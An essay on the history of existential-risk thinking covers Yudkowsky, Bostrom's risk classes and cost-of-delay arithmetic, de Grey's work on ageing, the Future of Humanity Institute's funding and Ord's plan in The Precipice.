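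Most of what people know about the rest of the reversal comes from autobiographical posts that Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 for the blog *Overcoming Bias*. He recalled that he first worked on an AI's morality as a precaution, in case there was no objective morality for it to discover, and that he changed his views gradually without admitting that the old ones were wrong. He wrote that in late 2002 he looked back at his early designs, saw what they would actually have done, and concluded that he could have destroyed the world.

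Yudkowsky made these claims in hindsight, and earlier documents support some better than others. The introduction of 2000 and *Creating Friendly AI* show that he moved from trusting any superintelligence to trusting only a carefully designed one, but they cannot confirm that the realisation was sudden, that it came in late 2002, or what his private reasons were for starting the work. On his website, he calls everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier obsolete, which fits the date, but he wrote that later too.

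His memory matches the record on one small point. In a 2008 post he quoted his father as saying that the present system would have outlawed cars to protect the saddle industry, and the same saying appears in *The Plan to Singularity*. But he was using his younger self to teach readers how clever people talk themselves into mistakes, and a sharp break between a foolish past and a wiser present suits that lesson better than a slow, untidy change would.

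The institute also changed its stated aim. Its founders had set out to cause an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which machines make themselves ever more intelligent. About ten years after the founding, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the institute "aims to reduce the risk of a catastrophe resulting from an intelligence explosion".

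Yudkowsky may not have given up the hope behind the original aim. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, a hostile article about a recent book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, argues that they still want superintelligence as quickly as possible and merely think people are not ready to build it. "As quickly as possible" seems wrong, since they want governments to stop the research, perhaps for decades. But the article is probably right that they object to building superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it, not to superintelligence as such.

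## Bostrom's argument for putting existential risk first

Yudkowsky put the survival of the species first in 2000 because he expected a war fought with nanotechnology within about fifteen years. Bostrom reached the same priority in 2002 with an argument that would hold even if the main danger turned out to be something else. The following year he calculated that a small reduction in risk would be worth delaying technological progress by millions of years. Yet by 2004 he had also written a fable urging people to cure ageing as fast as they could.

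### Learning without making the mistake

Bostrom argued in "Existential Risks" that trial and error cannot work for extinction, so people need to foresee new dangers and pay for precautions before anything has gone wrong. His earliest man-made example was the first atomic bomb, which some of its builders worried might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this could not have happened, but Bostrom considered it to have been an existential risk at the time, because people can only act on what they know.

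People can learn about a few dangers from smaller versions of them. Bostrom gave the example of meteors, since small impacts help scientists estimate the risk from large ones. Epidemics probably help in a similar way. But he thought most of the serious risks had no such precedent, and a replicator that can live on ordinary soil might destroy the biosphere the first time one escapes.

In the FAQ, Bostrom noted that people tend to leave the work of reducing existential risk to others, and countries are tempted to do the same. A country with a twentieth of the world's people gets roughly a twentieth of the benefit of reducing extinction risk. If it considers only its own citizens, it will turn down any measure that costs it more than a twentieth of what the measure is worth to everyone now alive. Future generations, who have the most to gain, cannot contribute at all.

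Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the total probability of an existential disaster below 25%. He called this a subjective opinion and did not calculate it from the dangers he listed. He added that the subject would deserve serious attention even if the probability were only about 1%.

### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom sorted existential disasters into four classes and took two of the names from T. S. Eliot's lines about the way the world ends.

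| Class | What happens | Some of Bostrom's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out fairly suddenly | Misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, badly programmed superintelligence, an engineered virus |
| Crunch | Human life goes on, but humanity permanently loses the chance to become posthuman | Exhausted resources, a world government that stops progress, technical obstacles that nobody can overcome |
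| Shriek | Posthumans come into being, but achieve only a very narrow part of what is possible and desirable | One uploaded mind takes control, a superintelligence pursues the wrong goals, a repressive regime rules the world |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually loses nearly everything we value | Evolution favours beings that don't care about those things, hostile aliens slowly conquer us |

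Bostrom tentatively ranked deliberate misuse of nanotechnology as the most probable of the bangs, followed by nuclear war. Third was the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and somebody turns it off, and fourth was badly programmed superintelligence. As an example of the fourth, he imagined a superintelligent machine that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns the whole solar system into a calculator, killing the person who asked.

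Bostrom's main example of a whimper involves uploaded minds and machine intelligences, which could copy themselves almost instantly and so evolve very quickly. Some of them, which Bostrom called "hobbyists", would spend part of their resources on things they enjoy, while others would spend everything on growth. If the two groups started out equal, and the hobbyists grew by 9% in each period and the others by 10%, the others would be about 96 times as large after 500 periods. They might then take whatever the hobbyists had left. This could happen without anyone planning it. Bostrom thought that preventing it might require a single authority at the highest level, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence.

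### How survival follows from transhumanist aims

Of Bostrom's types of existential disaster, only a "bang" has to kill everyone. If humanity lived on for ten million years in peace and reasonable comfort, but with the technology of 2002, his definitions would count this as an existential disaster because nobody would ever become posthuman, although most people would say that humanity had survived.

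Bostrom's argument let transhumanists keep their hopes while putting safety first. If only posthumans could live in the best future, then anything that permanently prevents that future is a disaster, and extinction is the most obvious example. Someone who wants very long lives and abundance for everybody therefore already has a reason to care about existential risk, even without a separate concern for the species. This argument was new, since Ettinger had left the survival of civilisation to others and Yudkowsky had given it priority only within one particular project.

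Torres has a point in tying the original concept to a posthuman civilisation, since three of Bostrom's four classes of existential risk mention posthumans in their definitions. But a reader who does not want posthumans can still accept most of Bostrom's practical advice. Bostrom thought crunches much less likely than bangs and did not want them to dominate people's thinking, and measures against nuclear war or engineered viruses protect everybody, whatever future they hope for.

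Bostrom wrote that without technology our chances of avoiding existential risks would be "nil". This follows from his definition of existential risk, under which a humanity that never develops the technology has suffered a crunch, so it isn't evidence that technology makes extinction less likely. Someone who mainly wants humanity to last could still ask whether a simpler society would last longer. Bostrom's list of risks gives some reason to think it might, since he traced nearly all the gravest ones to the activities of advanced civilisations.

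In the paper, Bostrom considered the view that a good posthuman future has to include many of the people who are alive now. On this view, even a smooth transition would count as a shriek if it took eighty years, because almost everyone now living would die before it was complete, unless cryonics or life extension saved them. He added in a note that the 150,000 deaths a day would then be part of a disaster that may already be existential. Ageing would itself be an existential risk, so it would make no sense to ask which of the two should come first. Max More had called death the "serial extinction of humanity" two years earlier. Bostrom did not endorse the view he was considering, and wrote that it rested on a deep problem about value, which he did not try to solve.

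### Maxipok and differential technological development

Bostrom condensed his advice into a rule he called Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome without existential disaster. He contrasted it with maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible result is least bad. Nobody can rule out every existential disaster, so the worst possible result of any action is that the world ends. Someone following maximin should therefore do whatever is best if the world is about to end, and Bostrom took this to mean throwing a party.

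Maxipok is extreme because it considers only the probability of an okay outcome. Suppose one policy gives an 80% chance of an okay outcome and ends ageing in ten years, while another gives an 81% chance and ends ageing in fifty. Maxipok favours the second, despite the extra forty years of deaths. Bostrom admitted that people have other moral aims and offered Maxipok only as a rule of thumb. He thought it would help donors and researchers because so few people worked on existential risk. A million dollars could make a vast difference to existential risk research, he wrote, but very little if spent on world peace.

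Bostrom's main advice on technology was differential technological development, which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protection arrives first. Like Drexler, he thought that nobody could fully enforce a ban. But governments and funders can change how fast different fields advance. In biology, for example, they could pay for vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while trying to hold back biological weapons.

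This answered Joy's call for relinquishment better than More's plan to accelerate did. In the earlier example of a weapon due five years before its defence, doubling the speed of all research still left the weapon first. Moving enough effort from the weapon to the defence can put the defence first without speeding up research as a whole.

Funders first have to know which technologies are dangerous, and Bostrom's own example shows how hard that can be. Researchers in Australia trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice accidentally created a form of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. They quickly published the work. Anyone classifying research as dangerous or protective beforehand would probably have approved the project as pest control.

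Bostrom thought changing the order might not be enough. If dangerous replicators were about to become easy to build and some countries refused controls, he believed other states might have to use force against those countries as a last resort. He also favoured better surveillance, provided that citizens could watch the authorities too. These measures might prevent a bang, but they would also be useful to the repressive world governments he had listed under crunches and shrieks. He knew that a dictator could abuse surveillance but still thought it worth promoting. That judgement depends on how likely each kind of disaster is, which he could only guess.

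### What a year's delay costs

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, began with an argument for haste. Stars are burning now, and their energy is going to waste when an advanced civilisation could use it to support people living good lives. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about $10^{13}$ stars. With sufficiently advanced technology, each could power about $10^{42}$ computing operations a second, and a simulated human mind would need about $10^{17}$. Dividing the total by the needs of one mind gives

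$$\frac{10^{13} \times 10^{42}}{10^{17}} = 10^{38}$$

human lives for every century, or roughly $10^{29}$ for every second. Readers who doubt that anyone could live in a computer can use his more cautious estimate, which allows ten billion biological people for each star. Even then, each second of delay costs more than ten trillion possible lives.

Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should put reducing existential risk ahead of speeding up technology, even though the reasoning so far seems to favour doing everything possible to speed it up. The future is so long that we would lose only a tiny part of it by arriving late, but all of it by going extinct.

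He gave the result without spelling out the steps, but they are short. Let $L$ be the number of years for which people could use the resources of space, and suppose that each of those years is equally valuable. If $L$ is a billion, a delay of one year loses a billionth of the total. Let $p$ be the chance that humanity gets there at all. A delay of $d$ years that raises this chance by one percentage point breaks even when

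$$(p + 0.01)(L - d) = pL, \quad\text{so}\quad d = \frac{0.01\,L}{p + 0.01}.$$

If the chance rises from 99% to 100%, $d$ is exactly ten million years. If it rises from 75% to 76%, which is about as optimistic as Bostrom was in 2002, $d$ is about 13 million years. He wrote that one percentage point was worth a delay of "over 10 million years" and that galaxies last for billions of years, so his figure fits a usable future of a billion years or more.

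His population estimates give the same answer. A billion years is $10^7$ centuries, which at $10^{38}$ lives a century makes $10^{45}$ lives, so reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth $10^{43}$ expected lives. Ten million years of delay is $10^5$ centuries, which also comes to $10^{43}$ lives. With his figure for biological people, about $10^{23}$ a century, both sides come to $10^{28}$. The number of lives per century cancels out, so the comparison doesn't depend on simulated minds.

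The comparison between safety and speed depends on how long the future lasts. If people could use those resources for only ten thousand years, a rise of one percentage point in the chance of success would be worth about a hundred years of delay. Discounting future well-being has a similar effect. Bostrom wrote that some discounting would not change his view that the waste is enormous, but the comparison is more sensitive to it. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a rise in the chance of success from 75% to 76% is worth a delay of only about sixteen months. Bostrom noted that utilitarians usually refuse to discount well-being just because it comes later, and his result holds only if the discount rate is almost zero.

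The result also depends on humanity being very safe once it has spread into space. If colonists faced a 0.1% risk of extinction every year, they could expect to last about a thousand years. Safety would still matter more than speed, because a one-year delay would lose almost nothing: the thousand years would begin a year later. But reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth only about ten years of civilisation instead of ten million, and a utilitarian would have a much weaker reason to prefer work on existential risk to, say, curing malaria.

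Bostrom's argument does not make delay good in itself. If the risk of extinction is 0.2% a year until some new technology removes it, waiting one year adds about 0.2 percentage points to the total risk, which by Bostrom's estimate is as bad as a two-million-year delay that adds no risk. A total utilitarian might therefore be in a great hurry, as Yudkowsky was, but only because hurrying seemed safer.

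People now mostly remember the paper for its argument about risk rather than its argument about delay. *Astronomical waste*, an encyclopaedia entry for readers interested in effective altruism, notes that later authors usually use the phrase to mean the value lost through extinction rather than through delay.

### If only people who will exist anyway count

Total utilitarians want the greatest possible sum of well-being, so they count people who will exist only if humanity survives. On a person-affecting view, an act matters only for how it affects people who exist or will exist anyway. Nobody loses by never being born on this view, so the $10^{45}$ possible lives don't count. Bostrom discussed this view in a separate section of the paper and reached a different conclusion.

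Bostrom first supposed that nobody alive at the time would live to enjoy the resources of space. Extinction would then take about 40 years of life from each of six billion people, or 240 billion years in all. He thought this a huge loss, but comparable with those from poverty, hunger and disease. A person-affecting utilitarian would therefore have to work out how to do the most good, which might not be by reducing existential risk.

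But Bostrom also thought it overconfident to give a breakthrough less than about a 1% chance of arriving in time for people alive today, because forecasts of technology are so often wrong. If it came, those people might live for billions of years with much greater mental powers. Extra years and abilities might keep their value, unlike extra money, which does little for someone already rich. In that case, even a 1% chance could be worth an enormous amount to each person alive.

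Both extinction and old age would deprive people of this chance. On the person-affecting view, delay is therefore a serious loss again, and safety has to be balanced against speed. By the earlier comparison based on the FAQ's figures, delaying the end of ageing by a year loses about as many lives as one percentage point of extinction risk. The loss from delay is smaller on the narrower figure in the trade magazine GEN (2014), which counts only the 100,000 deaths a day from age-related diseases. On this view, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point therefore justifies a delay of perhaps one to two years, while a total utilitarian would accept a delay of more than ten million years. Later writers have used models of this kind to argue about how much risk from AI people should accept to end ageing.

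Bostrom addressed his paper to people with different moral views and did not say which view he held. He wrote that for "standard utilitarians", reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". In the paper, this ranking applies only to people who accept the argument's premises, though many readers have taken it as Bostrom's own.

### The dragon and the missile

The *Journal of Medical Ethics* accepted Bostrom's best-known piece on ageing, *The Fable of the Dragon‑Tyrant* (Bostrom, 2005), in April 2004, the year after *Astronomical Waste* appeared. In the fable, a dragon eats a hundred thousand people a day, nearly all of them old, and people have given up fighting it. The king sends people to its mountain by train, and his advisers say that being eaten gives life its meaning. Engineers find a material that can pierce the dragon's scales, but the king doesn't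 read their petition because he is busy hunting a tiger that has killed one farmer. He finally pays for a missile, which takes twelve years to build. It kills the dragon, and he weeps because he did not start sooner.

The dragon stands for ageing. In a commentary after the story, Bostrom called the search for a cure an "urgent, screaming moral imperative". He wrote that about 70 people a minute were dying of ageing, so if the cure took 25 years instead of 24, the extra deaths would outnumber the population of Canada.

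Bostrom's fable leaves out existential risk rather than telling people to deal with it later. The story can seem to put ageing first, especially in the king's last speech, when he tells his courtiers that with the dragon dead they have time "to get things right" and to learn from their mistakes. But no danger in the story threatens the whole of humanity, before or after the dragon's death. The challenges Bostrom listed for the survivors were finding new purposes, dealing with overpopulation and perhaps colonising space.

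The king in the story also has to choose between speed and caution. A week before the planned launch, the chief engineer tells him that the missile is ready. Firing it that night would save 700,000 people, but a miss would set the project back by about four years. After nearly an hour's thought, the king sends her back to check everything again. At a hundred thousand deaths a day, about 146 million people would die in four years, so another week of checks is worth it if it lowers the chance of missing by more than about half a percentage point. The king is weighing lives in the way Bostrom had recommended for a person-affecting utilitarian. On the day of the launch, he even refuses to stop a last train with a thousand people on it, in case the change disturbs the dragon.

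If the first missile misses, the king can build another. The case for checking would be even stronger if the missile might have destroyed the kingdom, because extinction allows no second attempt.

The two pieces can be consistent. Research on ageing does not obviously increase the risk of extinction, and Bostrom wanted to pay for it by moving money from the treatment of individual diseases, not from work on safety. But the pieces conflict for anyone with only one career or donation to give. Bostrom blamed the king for lacking a sense of proportion when he chased a tiger and left the dragon alone. By the figures in *Astronomical Waste*, a total utilitarian would have to say much the same about people who fight the dragon while existential risk goes unattended. *Why SENS makes sense*, an article recommending donations to a foundation that funds research on ageing, accepts a similar ranking,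 calling this research "probably second or third after existential risk mitigation" on a total utilitarian view.

### De Grey's escape velocity

That foundation's chief scientist was Aubrey de Grey, who could more plausibly be said to put ageing first than Bostrom could. De Grey proposed treating ageing as seven kinds of damage that build up in cells and tissues, and repairing each periodically. He thought the first treatments might give a middle-aged person only about thirty more healthy years. But researchers would use that time to improve the treatments, so the same person could then have a better repair, and so on indefinitely.

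De Grey (2004), in *Escape Velocity*, put a number on how fast medicine would have to improve. At the ages when most people die, the chance of dying rises by about 10% with each year of age. If medicine lowers the chance of dying at every age by 10% a year, then a person whose risk this year is $m$ will face a risk next year of

$$m \times 1.10 \times 0.90 = 0.99\,m.$$

If growing older no longer made death more likely, a small difference in birth dates would matter a great deal. De Grey thought the first person to live to 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150, because the older person would be too frail by the time good treatments arrived.

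In a conference paper, *Modest and dramatic human life extension*, de Grey (2006) accepted that if treatments could add only thirty years, there might be a serious case for spending the money on people in poor countries who die of diseases that doctors already know how to treat. He thought escape velocity removed that objection, because anyone who received the first treatments in time could expect to live for more than a thousand years. He therefore argued for urgency, since each year of delay would condemn another group of people to an early death.

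The argument depends on later treatments continuing to arrive on time. If progress stops after the first round, patients gain thirty years and the comparison with poor countries applies again. De Grey was also unsure when effective treatments for people would arrive. In 2004 he thought they were at least 25 years away and might take a hundred.

He compared ageing with extinction directly in *Living to 1000*, a later interview published by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Asked whether donors should support his foundation or a group working on friendly AI, he replied that he had never been convinced that killing all humans at once was "all that much worse" than killing 150,000 a day. The only difference he could see was that more people would exist in the long run, and he asked, "so what?"

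This is a person-affecting view, put more bluntly than Bostrom ever put it. Taken literally, the reply leaves out what people now alive would lose. At 150,000 deaths a day, it would take about 110 years for six billion people to die, and most of them would have decades of life first. But de Grey was probably comparing both outcomes with a life of a thousand years, and someone who dies at 40 or at 80 loses nearly all of that.

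His own forecast also gives him a reason to fear extinction, because people who might live for a thousand years have more to lose from it. He did not ask people to leave extinction until later, though he predicted a good deal of progress against ageing before AI was ready. He told 80,000 Hours that he strongly supported building AI, because it would solve all other technological problems if people did it right, and that he wanted work on both AI and ageing pursued as aggressively as possible.

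*The irrationality of human confidence that an ageless existence would be better*, a 2024 paper, argues that people cannot know whether life without ageing would be better or worse, so it is irrational for humanity to dedicate itself to achieving it. De Grey had already given a reasonable reply in his conference paper. Once the treatments exist, people can see how they work in practice, and societies that dislike the result can refuse them, as the Amish refuse much modern technology. Someone who regrets taking the treatment can stop, but people who die before it is available never get to choose.

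### Should possible people count?

De Grey's "so what?" is also an objection to Bostrom's calculation. Many people find it strange to count a failure to create someone as a loss. Most people also dislike another consequence of total utilitarianism, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion: a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose members are all very happy.

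A small survey suggests that the British public does not think like total utilitarians. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* reports unpublished research in which 198 people chose between possible future worlds. Of these, 69% preferred two million people living for 100 years to 64 million living for 75. The larger population would have 24 times as many years of life in total, so a total utilitarian should choose it. The preference nearly vanished when members of the smaller population lived for 200 years, with only 52% choosing it. The survey did not ask about extinction, though, and someone who prefers a smaller population may still think that having no people at all would be terrible.

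Bostrom replied that his argument needs much less than total utilitarianism. It still holds if people value friendship, character or beauty as well as happiness, and even if they think each extra life adds a little less than the one before, as long as some important part of what they value keeps growing with the number of people who enjoy it. This answers the objection that utilitarians have too narrow an idea of a good life. It does not persuade someone who thinks extra people add nothing, and Bostrom did not claim that it would. For that reader, he offered the person-affecting calculation, in which extinction is still very bad but no longer outweighs everything else.

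### Very small chances of very large gains

Another objection is to Bostrom's claim that, for a utilitarian, "even the slightest effect" on the probability of colonising space outweighs any effect on its timing. With $10^{45}$ lives at stake, an action that reduced the risk of extinction by one part in $10^{36}$ would be worth as much as saving a billion people for certain. No one could measure such an effect or tell whether the action would increase the risk instead. Anybody with a far-fetched plan to save the world could claim a chance of that size, and a strict utilitarian would have to take them seriously.

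Bostrom's own figures offer a partial defence. He put the risk of disaster at 25% or more, so he was not asking people to worry about something very unlikely. Governments acting together might reduce that risk by whole percentage points, which would be worth doing for the sake of people already alive, without counting future generations.

The defence is weaker for one person choosing a career or a charity, whose effect on the total risk is bound to be tiny. A tiny effect can still be worth pursuing. A voter, for example, has very little chance of deciding an election, but can estimate that chance from past elections and knows which way the vote will count. A researcher on existential risk in 2003 had no such record to use. It was probably sensible to prefer work with an identifiable way to make people safer, such as tracking asteroids or stockpiling medicines against epidemics, both of which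 Bostrom had recommended in 2002. For other projects, a donor learns almost nothing from multiplying by $10^{45}$, because a small mistake about whether the project helps or harms is multiplied as well.

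## From human enhancement to existential risk at Oxford

In 2005, two years after arguing that utilitarians should put existential risk first, Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Its first major project was on improving people's minds, but it later became a leading centre for research on the dangers of AI. The institute had to divide its staff and budget among projects, so what it worked on is evidence of its priorities, along with what its members wrote.

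### Who chose human enhancement

The money came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur and futurist who gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005. A small part of this paid for the institute, initially for three years. According to Ough, Bostrom heard about Martin's plans from Julian Savulescu, another philosopher interested in human enhancement. The story told at the institute is that Bostrom won Martin over at a dinner by talking about both existential risk and transhumanism, though he no longer remembers which dinner was which.

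The institute also combined the two subjects on its first website, in October 2005, without ranking them. It promised there to evaluate humanity's "long-term prospects" and to study how technology might "change human beings and transform the human condition".

The EU-funded ENHANCE project ran from 2006 to 2008. *eu enhance project* (2006), a blog post that quotes the project's website, lists its subjects as cognition, mood, sporting performance and ageing. The institute and its Oxford neighbour, the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, worked on cognition. Sandberg also describes later work on memory, genetic selection and the biology of love, but his survey of the enhancement research includes no study of ageing. So even if the staff had cared more about enhancement than survival, that would not mean they put ageing, scarcity and suffering first.

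The EU had chosen the subject before the institute existed. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the project addressed a topic in the 2004 work programme on science and society, under which the EU sought work on the ethics of enhancing mental and physical capacities. Sandberg recalls that the Oxford staff produced the "deliverables" they owed while protecting time for the questions that really interested them.

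He also quotes an online comment from someone at the institute, who complained that a lack of private donations forced them to chase academic grants and do less relevant work. The commenter had a motive to blame the grants, because they worried that donors might hold this work against them. But the complaint fits the EU's choice of topic, and it doesn't rest only on Sandberg's memory.

The staff's interest in enhancement was real, though. In 2006 Bostrom and Toby Ord, a computer scientist turned philosopher and one of the institute's early recruits, published the reversal test. Suppose someone thinks it would be bad to make people more intelligent. The test is to ask them whether making people less intelligent would be good. Someone who objects to both changes needs a reason to think the present level is about right, and without one may be biased in favour of the status quo. The institute's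 work on cognitive enhancement continued for about two years after the EU project, and Sandberg carried on with related research after that. The grant probably explains how much time the staff spent on enhancement better than why they found it interesting.

### Catastrophes in the same years

Bostrom studied catastrophes while the enhancement work was still under way. In 2005 he and the physicist Max Tegmark published a paper on disasters that nobody could observe and survive, such as a collapse of the vacuum of space that destroys everything it reaches. Our survival alone is weak evidence that such disasters are rare, as it is for the nanotechnology war that Yudkowsky had expected.

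Bostrom and Tegmark found a way round this, which Ord explained in *How can we save the world?* (2021), an interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast. Intelligent life could perhaps have appeared on Earth 100 million years earlier than it did. If a planet had an even chance of surviving each million years, its chance of surviving the extra 100 million would be one in $2^{100}$. Nearly all observers would then live on planets where intelligence appeared about as early as it could. We don't seem to be especially early, so these disasters are probably rare.

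In April 2008, Sandberg was working out on a whiteboard how fast a tiny black hole would grow inside a planet, because some people feared that particle accelerators might create one. He, Ord and Rafaela Hillerbrand later published a more general warning about such calculations. When experts calculate that a disaster is extremely unlikely, the chance that they have made a mistake may be larger than the probability they calculated. Suppose a safety report puts the risk at one in a billion, but one such report in a thousand contains a serious error, and the risk in those cases is really one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about

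$$\frac{1}{1000} \times \frac{1}{1000} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000},$$

which is a thousand times the published figure.

Also in 2008, the last year of ENHANCE, Bostrom and Milan Ćirković published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection on dangers including asteroids, nuclear war, totalitarianism and nanotechnology. The institute held a conference on the same subject, where Eliezer Yudkowsky spoke. AI was only one of several topics. The institute's few researchers were studying enhancement and extinction at the same time.

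### The chapter on AI

By 2010 the institute had begun to wind down its work on cognitive enhancement. Sandberg says this was because the academic debate had settled into fairly fixed positions and because enhancement seemed likely to matter less over the coming years than AI and global catastrophes. Under the problems-first ordering, the staff should have continued until people had overcome their limits. Nobody claimed that this had happened, but the staff moved on because they thought they could do more good elsewhere.

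Bostrom had started a book on existential risk in 2009, and the chapter on AI kept growing. In January 2011 the institute held its first conference on AI and circulated an early manuscript. It hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 to work on technical AI safety, a considerable commitment for such a small group.

The chapter became *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, in which Bostrom argued that creating superintelligent AI would probably be humanity's last great act, for good or ill. Institute researchers had meanwhile been developing the idea that high intelligence does not guarantee good behaviour. Yudkowsky had believed the opposite in 1996. They also argued that machines with very different goals might behave in similarly dangerous ways unless their designers prevented it.

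According to Sandberg, members of the institute had worried about AI for many years before it became a core part of their research. So they mostly changed how they spent their time, though Bostrom also changed his ranking of the dangers. In 2002 he ranked badly programmed superintelligence fourth among the likely causes of sudden extinction, but in 2014 he published a whole book about it.

### Money and staff

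*Superintelligence* was a bestseller, and Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it. The institute's income rose sharply in the following years. These are the main sums in Sandberg's report:

| Period | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2012 | James Martin's school at Oxford | £1.3 million |
| 2012–2014 | The same school, for research on future technology | £1.2 million, plus £225,000 from a private donor |
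| 2013–2016 | Amlin, a reinsurance company | £0.9 million |
| Before 2016 | Private individuals | £760,000 |
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute, for the institute's researchers | $1.8 million |
| After *Superintelligence* | European Research Council, for work on decisions under deep uncertainty | €2 million |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy, a foundation | £1.6 million |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | £13.3 million |

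The first grant was only about £200,000 a year, which made outside projects hard to refuse. Sandberg attributes 60% of the institute's funding from 2005 to 2016 to Martin's school, 20% to Amlin and 20% to private donors. He leaves out the EU grant, so we can't tell from his figures what share of the early budget depended on enhancement.

Amlin funded research into whether insurers that all relied on the same catastrophe models might all fail together. Sandberg calls this research useful but not "a natural fit", and the institute later handed it over to others. The grant doesn't show that Bostrom thought insurance mattered more than extinction, and we should be equally careful about what we conclude from ENHANCE.

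The order of events also shows that large donations from people worried about AI did not start the institute's turn to AI. Those donations came only from 2015, whereas the enhancement work was ending by 2010 and the institute had made both safety hires by 2012. The donors later made the programme much bigger. Martin's school may have helped earlier, since in 2011 it agreed to fund research on "future transformative technologies", a topic that suited work on AI well.

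The best evidence of what the staff wanted to do comes from the years when they had Open Philanthropy's money, which Sandberg writes was unrestricted. The 2018 grant was more than three times the total from Martin's school, Amlin and private donors between 2005 and 2016. The institute had grown to about 40 people by the eve of the pandemic. Its AI governance programme, launched in 2017, became its largest team, and another team worked on biological risks. Even this evidence is limited, because Open Philanthropy had chosen to support an institute whose priorities it already shared.

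The institute left a large part of the 2018 grant unspent, because Oxford's philosophy faculty had limited capacity to hire and then froze hiring in 2020. Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that every former staff member he interviewed thought the university's restrictions were meant to throttle their work. The university gave him only a general statement. The magazine that published his article has itself received money from Open Philanthropy. The institute closed in April 2024.

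### Effective altruism began with poverty

Ord worked on global poverty before he became known for work on existential risk. He had read Peter Singer's argument that if you would ruin your coat to save a drowning child, you should also give up the price of a coat to save a child far away. He pledged to give away everything he earned above a modest allowance. In 2009 he met a graduate student called Will Crouch, now Will MacAskill, who helped him found Giving What We Can. Its members give 10% of their income to charities they consider effective. Andy Fitch, introducing an interview with Ord, put their pledges at more than $1.5 billion.

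This was the beginning of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the best ways of doing good and put them into practice. Ord had found that some health programmes in poor countries achieve many times as much per pound as others. If one programme does a hundred times as much good as another, a donor who picks the less effective one loses 99% of the good they could have done.

The same habit of comparison led some members to existential risk. Ord described three groups of effective altruists to Lucas Perry in the Future of Life Institute interview *The Precipice*: those who want to help people in other countries, those who want to help animals, and the longtermists, who want to help future generations.

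Each group also has to show that it can do some good. Ord raised the obvious objection to the longtermists: future people will probably be richer and more capable than us, so they should be better at solving their own problems. His answer was existential risk, because later generations, if there are any, could not undo a disaster that permanently ruined humanity's prospects.

Ord was describing three groups that existed at the same time, so effective altruism did not simply replace poverty with existential risk, although he and MacAskill had increasingly worked on the third. Sandberg says the movement took ideas about existential risk from the institute, and the institute learned from the movement to choose topics by asking what difference its own work would make. Effective altruists worked on poverty first, but this did not require them to believe that work on survival should wait until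 poverty had ended.

### Ord's sequence

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord argued that humanity's power had grown much faster than its wisdom, and that over the next few centuries people would either act decisively to protect their future or probably lose it. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six, compared with about one in a hundred for the twentieth century. He thought the biggest dangers were engineered pandemics and AI that does not share human goals.

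His plan has three stages, which are close to the problems-first ordering in reverse.

| Stage | Problems-first ordering | Ord's sequence |
|---|---|---|
| First | End ageing, scarcity and suffering | Reach existential security, by making existential risk low and keeping it low |
| Second | Secure humanity's long-term survival | Hold a long reflection on what is good and what sort of future to aim for |
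| Third | None | Fulfil humanity's potential |

Existential security requires more than getting through one dangerous century. If the risk stayed at one in six, humanity would last six centuries on average. Even at 1%, the average would be only a hundred centuries, a twentieth of the time that people have already existed. The risk therefore has to keep falling. If it started at one in six and halved every century, the chance of never having a catastrophe would be

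$$\prod_{k=0}^{\infty}\left(1-\frac{1}{6\cdot 2^{k}}\right) \approx 0.70.$$

With a constant risk of any size, that chance would be zero.

Ord did not think that settling other planets would be enough. A colony on Mars would survive an asteroid hitting the Earth, but a war or a hostile AI could reach both planets. He estimated that if settlements removed half of the present risk, humanity would last about twelve centuries on average instead of six. He didn't ask people to give up new technologies, but he wanted developers to treat managing the risks as part of the cost of doing business. He also wanted better protective technology and international institutions.

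The problems-first ordering has no equivalent of the second stage, because its supporters would already know what they wanted. Ord thought people could put off deciding what is ultimately good, as long as they avoided the futures that are clearly among the worst. He took much the same view of large changes to human beings. He told Perry that humanity might need to change as a caterpillar does when it becomes a butterfly, but that later generations could make that choice. He also did not want the idea to distract readers who were new to it. Enhancement, the subject of the institute's first major project, had become something to decide after survival was secure.

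In practice, the first two stages may be hard to separate. To stop small groups from making dangerous pathogens, governments might introduce surveillance strict enough to discourage the free debate that reflection needs. The designers of a very powerful AI might also have to decide what it should value before much reflection had taken place, and their choice could be difficult to reverse. Ord's sequence works best if humanity can become safe without fixing too much else about its future in the process.

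The third stage includes much of what the early transhumanists hoped for. According to *The Precipice*, a future of billions of years would give people enough time to end disease, poverty and injustice. Ord also argued that humanity would lose little by waiting. As the universe expands, distant galaxies move permanently out of reach, but each year this removes only about one part in five billion of humanity's potential, or one part in five million over a thousand years. That figure measures the loss to humanity as a whole, though, and people who are poor or dying now would not live to benefit after a thousand years of caution.

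Ord's proposal left room to help those people. In 2021 he said that humanity spent more on ice cream than on reducing existential risk. He suggested at least matching the spending on ice cream, and then perhaps spending around one to a few per cent of the world's income. That would leave nearly all of it for other purposes, including work on poverty and ageing. A strict problems-first ordering would mean spending nothing on survival until the other problems were solved.

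### The case for helping the poor first

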